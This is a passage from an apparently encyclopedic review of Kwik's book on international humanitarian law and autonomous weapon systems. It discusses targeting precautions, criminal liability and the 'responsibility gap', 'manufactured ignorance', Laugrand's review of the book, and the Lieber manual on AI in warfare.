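Article 57(2)(c) requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Laugrand lists it among the five targeting rules Kwik examines. With an AWS, the commander may not know exactly when or where the weapon will fire. Narrower limits on area and time also make warnings more effective, because residents can more easily avoid one building for an hour than a whole district for a day. The commander might want to tell residents what confuses the weapon, but the enemy would then learn it too.

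### Cancelling or suspending an attack

Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the incidental harm would be excessive. A pilot who sees children run into the target area can cancel the attack. If an AWS is operating without a communications link, such a change may not become apparent to anyone. Read literally, the rule would not apply in that case, and a commander could avoid the duty by not watching.

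Artillery raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since nobody can recall a shell. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two at a place someone chose. An AWS may search for hours, and the commander's original judgement becomes less reliable the longer it searches.

According to Laugrand, Kwik applies the duty to the commander, who must stop the attack if the target becomes unlawful or the losses appear excessive. In *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack*, he uses the attack's scope to work out how often the duty to verify or cancel arises. In the afternoon example, this suggests the commander should be able to stop the weapon after it fires at one tank and before it moves to the next road. Without a link, the commander could come close to this by setting the weapon to stop after each engagement or limiting it to a few minutes. If the weapon allows neither, the commander could use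 it only where conditions are unlikely to change during the mission.

### Whether the weapon is worth using

An attack may pass all these tests and still be a poor use of an AWS. Laugrand reports that Kwik devotes a chapter to whether an AWS is worth using, in which he points out that many advantages attributed to AWS are not exclusive to them. Commanders therefore have to weigh the benefits against the risks.

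Kwik and Van Engers had collected the usual reasons for automating weapons, at least two of which do not require a trained model. One is to keep soldiers out of danger, which a remote-controlled drone also does. Another is speed, since a force that observes, decides and acts faster than its enemy has an advantage. The Phalanx gun, which does not need a trained model, has long reacted to incoming missiles faster than a person could.

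A stronger reason to use an AWS is that it can keep working when the enemy jams radio links, while a remote-controlled drone can't. But against a stationary target, a missile with preset coordinates doesn't need a link either. Some people also expect machines to make fewer errors than soldiers, who are prone to emotion and bias, but whether they do depends heavily on the place and the task.

The remaining benefit of an AWS is its ability to recognise varied or moving targets in changing surroundings without a person's help, which is hard to program by hand. This benefit is greatest in complicated places such as towns, where civilians are close by and the commander is least able to predict mistakes. An AWS is much easier to use lawfully at sea or in an empty desert, but a simpler weapon is also more likely to be good enough there.

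Kwik's risk-benefit chart, as he explains in the Lieber Institute summary, weighs the unique advantages of AI against the difficulty of using the system lawfully. He modelled it on the matrices that armed forces already use to assess risk and collateral damage, so he expects it to fit their existing policies and be easy to teach. An underwater drone that hunts submarines in a closed area, where no radio link works, would do well on such a chart. A drone that looks for fighters in civilian clothes would do badly if a person could fly an ordinary drone over the same streets.

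The comparison covers only weapons the commander could use lawfully, so a large benefit cannot excuse an unlawful attack. If another weapon would work equally well with less danger to civilians, the duty to take precautions in choosing means of attack may require the commander to use it.

The flowcharts at the end of the book combine these steps. Commanders and their legal advisers work through the second one before an attack is ordered, and it includes attack scope as an aid to their thinking. The flowchart can keep a hurried commander from forgetting a question, but the commander still has to judge whether ten deaths are excessive or whether closing a road is feasible.

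The afternoon attack on the four tanks illustrates the process, though the details here are invented. The commander confirms that the IOE covers a city like this one in daylight, and excludes the tram lines from the search area. Because the tanks are far apart, the commander assesses each strike as a separate attack, and rejects the one beside the clinic. The commander then warns residents near the other three tanks and sets the weapon to stop after each engagement. The remaining attacks may now be lawful. But the tanks are guarding known roads and not moving, so guided missiles given their coordinates could probably destroy them with far less preparation.

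## Criminal liability and the reception of the book

Even if a commander follows every step of Kwik's procedure, the weapon may kill people it should have spared. A court can convict a soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian, but when an AWS mistakes a civilian for a soldier, perhaps nobody wanted or expected the death. The "responsibility gap" is the worry that no court could convict anyone in such a case.

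In the University of Amsterdam's *Upgrade of the military handbook* (2024), Kwik remarked that many people believe nobody is responsible when a system makes a mistake, whereas he usually holds the commander responsible. But a commander can be responsible for an attack without being guilty of a crime, and Kwik is more cautious about guilt. He thinks there is a gap in criminal liability, but a narrower one than critics of the weapons describe.

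### The criminal act and the state of mind

According to Laugrand, Kwik argues that the criminal act should be the human decision to activate the system in particular circumstances, rather than the weapon's shot. The shot is then a consequence of that decision, much as an explosion is a consequence of firing a shell. Most crimes require both an act and a state of mind such as intent. Treating the shot as the act would therefore seem to leave a very wide gap in responsibility, because a machine has no intentions and no court can usefully punish it.

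A prosecutor has to prove what the commander knew and wanted when activating the weapon. A commander who learns an hour later that a school is in the search area did not know it at activation, but failing to stop the weapon after learning this could breach the duty to cancel the attack.

Laugrand calls the mental element the heart of the problem. Because AI models are complex and opaque, commanders are less able to notice or anticipate the risks of using them. How much this matters depends on the degree of fault that the crime requires.

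### From intent to negligence

Suppose a commander activates an AWS to hunt for tanks in a town, and it destroys a tram, killing twelve passengers. The commander's guilt depends on what the commander knew and wanted.

In the simplest case, the commander knows that the weapon mistakes trams for tanks and sends it to the tram line to kill the passengers. Kwik sees no particular obstacle to convicting the commander of intended harm. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, argues that autonomous weapons would leave most unlawful deaths unpunished, but accepts that a commander who used one intending to kill civilians would be guilty. It adds that this guilt could still be hard to prove, since the operator and the programmers could each blame the other.

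Suppose the commander wants only to destroy tanks, but knows that the weapon fires at every tram and that a full one will pass during the mission. The commander regrets that people will die but launches anyway. Kwik thinks the commander is generally liable here too. Massingham and McKenzie explain in *Weapons reviews* that, under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor must generally prove that the accused either intended the consequence or knew it was "virtually certain".

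A commander is harder to hold liable when the harm is only a known risk. Suppose the commander has read that the weapon mistakes one tram in twenty for a tank, and expects three trams to pass. The chance that it fires at one or more is about 14%. Accepting that risk without good reason is reckless, but 14% is far from virtual certainty, and Massingham and McKenzie point out that the statute does not impose liability for recklessness.

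Other courts may be stricter. Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, writes that recklessness is enough for some war crimes under international law and most national legal systems. Mun-eon Park made a similar argument at a meeting at the National University of Singapore, saying that people who foresee possible unlawful harm and go ahead may still be liable (NUS Centre for International Law, *AI Manual Workshop*, 2026). The same commander might therefore be acquitted in The Hague and convicted by a national court. The defence has little to do with AI, because a commander who took a 14% risk with an ordinary missile could also use it.

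AI adds a further difficulty when the commander cannot tell what the risk is. Suppose the commander knows that trained models sometimes misidentify things for no obvious reason, but has heard nothing about trams. Laugrand reports that Kwik calls such risks "generic" or "unknown", and that the technology can make it impossible to assess their nature and extent. Even a court that punishes recklessness would struggle with this case. If vague awareness that models can fail were enough, every commander who used an AWS would be reckless whenever it killed the wrong person. But a rule that such awareness is never enough would make the commanders who knew least about their weapons the safest from prosecution.

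The weapon's IOE could help a court assess what a commander knew about the risk. A commander who stays within the IOE has some reason to believe that the remaining risk is small, while one who knowingly goes outside it has been told that nobody has validated the weapon for those conditions. That warning is more specific than the general knowledge that AI can fail.

Finally, suppose the weapon's test report described the problem with trams, but the commander never opened it. That is negligence, which depends on what a careful commander would have known, so the prosecutor need not prove that this commander was aware of the risk. According to Laugrand, Kwik finds that AWS raise no significant obstacle to liability for negligence. However, a prosecutor can rely on negligence only where it is a crime, and a statute that generally excludes recklessness will rarely cover negligence, which is less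 serious.

In *Accountability in Autonomous Combat*, Vuletić (2025) therefore proposes a new offence of negligent deployment of autonomous weapon systems. It would apply to people and organisations responsible for designing, deploying or controlling fully AI weapons if their negligence caused unlawful harm or created a substantial risk of it. The commander with the unread report could be guilty even if every tram got through safely. But the offence would not cover a commander whose weapon failed in a way that a careful person could not have discovered.

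### Manufactured ignorance

The difference between a known and a generic risk gives commanders a reason not to learn more about a weapon's risks. Kwik calls the result "manufactured ignorance". In Laugrand's summary, it arises when commanders could learn more, for instance by analysing earlier deployments, but deliberately neglect to do so for operational or practical reasons.

Suppose the weapon destroys a tram in March, and the commander receives a report that it hit a civilian vehicle. If a gun crew had done this, an officer could usually work out why. The cause is harder to identify with a trained model, and might be the shape of the tram, the low sun or a damaged camera. If the commander orders an inquiry and it finds that the tram's shape was the cause, sending the weapon back to the tram line in April means knowingly taking a risk. Without an inquiry, the commander knows only that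 the weapon hit a civilian vehicle once, and is less likely to be convicted if it hits another.

Kwik has since developed this argument in *I Plead Ignorance* (2026), an article in the US Naval War College's journal. He works through several targeting scenarios, then formally models how a commander's state of mind changes after hearing of an incident, depending on whether the commander inquires further. He concludes that commanders can remain ignorant even after an earlier attack has killed civilians. He also concludes that the law gives them a perverse incentive to neglect their duties to monitor their weapons and study the results of their attacks, because they can avoid criminal liability by doing so.

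The incentive not to investigate is weaker than it first appears, because a commander who investigates and then keeps the weapon away from trams has little to fear from what they learn. It matters most to a commander who wants to keep using the weapon without restrictions. But nobody knows before the investigation whether the remedy will be a small change to the search area or the withdrawal of a weapon the unit badly needs.

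Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crimes. According to Human Rights Watch, information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry" obliges the superior to investigate. An officer who hears that a platoon has been shooting prisoners, for example, must look into it. But the doctrine requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a weapon cannot commit one because it has no state of mind. The doctrine therefore does not apply to a commander who ignores reports about a weapon.

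Human Rights Watch also asked whether an unlawful act by one robot would put a commander on notice about that robot alone or about every robot of the same make or programming. The broader view is more convincing for weapons that run identical software, since they probably share its faults. It is harder to say whether a robot's mistaking a civilian for a soldier should also put the commander on notice that it may misjudge proportionality.

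### Whether the gap counts against the weapons

Human Rights Watch argued that punishment deters future crimes and shows victims that someone has been condemned for what they suffered. International law also obliges States to prosecute serious violations. If a weapon can do what would be a war crime had a person intended it, and nobody is guilty, punishment serves neither purpose and States have nobody to prosecute. Human Rights Watch concluded that States should close this gap by banning weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control.

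It argued that civil claims could not replace prosecution. In the United States, the armed forces are immune from lawsuits over wartime combat and over acts in foreign countries, and contractors who build weapons to government specifications have similar protection. A fund that paid victims without establishing fault would not hold anyone to account.

Kwik treats activating the weapon as the criminal act, but that alone does not answer this argument. Human Rights Watch considered treating the weapon as an operator's tool and thought the result would be much the same, because the operator would probably not have foreseen the deaths. Kwik's commander differs somewhat from this operator, having studied the weapon and limited where and when it can fire. These steps make some accidents foreseeable and prevent others, but some unforeseeable accidents will remain.

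Kwik regards some of these remaining gaps as criminal law working as intended, since it exists to punish people who are at fault. Crootof goes at least as far, arguing that without wilful human action no one "can--or should--be held criminally liable". She proposes holding States responsible for the harm instead, through what she calls war torts. Human Rights Watch accepts part of the premise, writing that it would be unjust to hold commanders liable for acts they could not prevent because of a "genuine lack of knowledge".

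Both sides would therefore acquit a commander whose weapon failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. They disagree about whether armed forces should have a weapon that can kill civilians without anyone being at fault. Ordinary weapons can do this too, for example when a missile's guidance fails and it hits a house, so blameless accidents alone are a weak reason for a ban. The case for a ban would be stronger if autonomous weapons made such deaths much more common, or made it easy for commanders to keep themselves blameless. Kwik's work on manufactured ignorance supports the latter concern, although he wants to correct the incentive to stay ignorant and keep the weapons.

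In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) disputes the idea that targeting mistakes will always leave an accountability gap. She also challenges the claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people.

### Laugrand's review

Kwik's thesis attracted some attention in the Netherlands. The Asser Institute (2024) reported that the newspaper *Het Parool* ran an article on it and that *Folia*, the University of Amsterdam's magazine, interviewed him in Dutch and English. The book seems to have received less attention. Laugrand's review in the *Revue québécoise de droit international* appears to be the only one so far, and few other scholars seem to have discussed the book's arguments in any depth in 2025 or 2026. The book is about two years old and legal scholarship is slow to appear, so the limited response is weak evidence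 about its quality.

Laugrand was a master's student in international law when he wrote the review, and his research is on the use of autonomous weapons in cities. He praises the book's technical depth and the way Kwik combines it with a detailed breakdown of the targeting rules. He observes that other legal writers tend to say a weapon must be "sufficiently reliable", or something similar, without explaining what that means. Kwik identifies what a commander has to examine, such as the density of civilians, the weather and the length of the mission. Laugrand considers this attention to the operational environment one of the book's great strengths, because legal scholars too often neglect that environment.

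He has two objections. The first is that the book is hard to follow without prior knowledge of both IHL and either AI or autonomous military technology, and so is for specialists. This is awkward for a book about helping commanders decide under pressure. In the Lieber Institute summary, Kwik acknowledges that commanders will not have time to scrutinise "half a dozen AI accuracy metrics" while planning an attack.

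Kwik answers the objection with his three flowcharts, along with checklists and diagrams, so that a commander doesn't have to read the whole book. A legal adviser could study the book in peacetime and bring only the flowcharts to an operation. This meets much of the objection, but someone still has to explain the ideas behind the flowcharts, such as attack scope, to the people using them. A trial with serving officers would show how much explanation those users need.

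Laugrand's second objection is that the technical detail overshadows the legal analysis. He finds that Kwik sometimes skims over the rules of IHL or reduces them to a few references, particularly to meaningful human control. Kwik spends about 100 pages on the technology and about 40 on the targeting rules, which partly supports the objection. But this comparison leaves out the chapter that relates a weapon's technical properties to its legal assessment and the whole part on criminal liability. Laugrand himself also describes the chapter on the targeting rules as an in-depth study.

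The balance is reasonable where the law is settled. It takes little space to establish that a commander may not attack a tram full of civilians, but a good deal to explain why a weapon might do so. The objection is more persuasive where Kwik's reading of the law is contestable. He covers five targeting rules in 40 pages, and an average of eight pages each is not much space to persuade a sceptical government that every context control is an obligation, or that using a weapon outside its IOE is presumptively indiscriminate.

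### A manual on AI in warfare

The experts now drafting a manual on AI in warfare will have more room for such questions. Kwik called for one in February 2024, and drafting began on 15 January 2025, according to the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*. The law professors Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts lead the project, and Kwik has joined as a drafter. His proposal did not necessarily prompt the project, since Watts told the Singapore workshop that the Tallinn Manuals had inspired it and the rapid spread of military AI had motivated it.

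Like Kwik, the manual's directors want to give commanders and legal advisers a practical guide to existing law, without creating new rules. But the manual's scope is wider than the book's. The project initially focused on lethal autonomous weapons and now includes systems that only help people make decisions. Watts also wants the manual to capture a broad range of reasonable legal views, whereas Kwik argues for his own. If the drafters take up Kwik's ideas about the IOE or attack scope, they may present them as one position among several.

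In Singapore, Kwik discussed draft papers that went beyond the commander's decisions. He argued that lawyers can no longer concentrate on the moment of deployment or attack, because a system's training data and design shape its behaviour and legality long before anyone uses it.

Speakers at the workshop also returned to the responsibility gap. Fan Yang suggested assessing responsibility collectively across humans and machines, which is hard to reconcile with Kwik's focus on a human decision. Using a fictional case in which a weapon kills civilians within milliseconds, Drexx Laggui argued that investigators could still trace responsibility through the decisions to buy, test and deploy it. The participants did not settle the matter, and the NUS Centre for International Law described it as central to future work on the manual, which it expects to appear in 2028.
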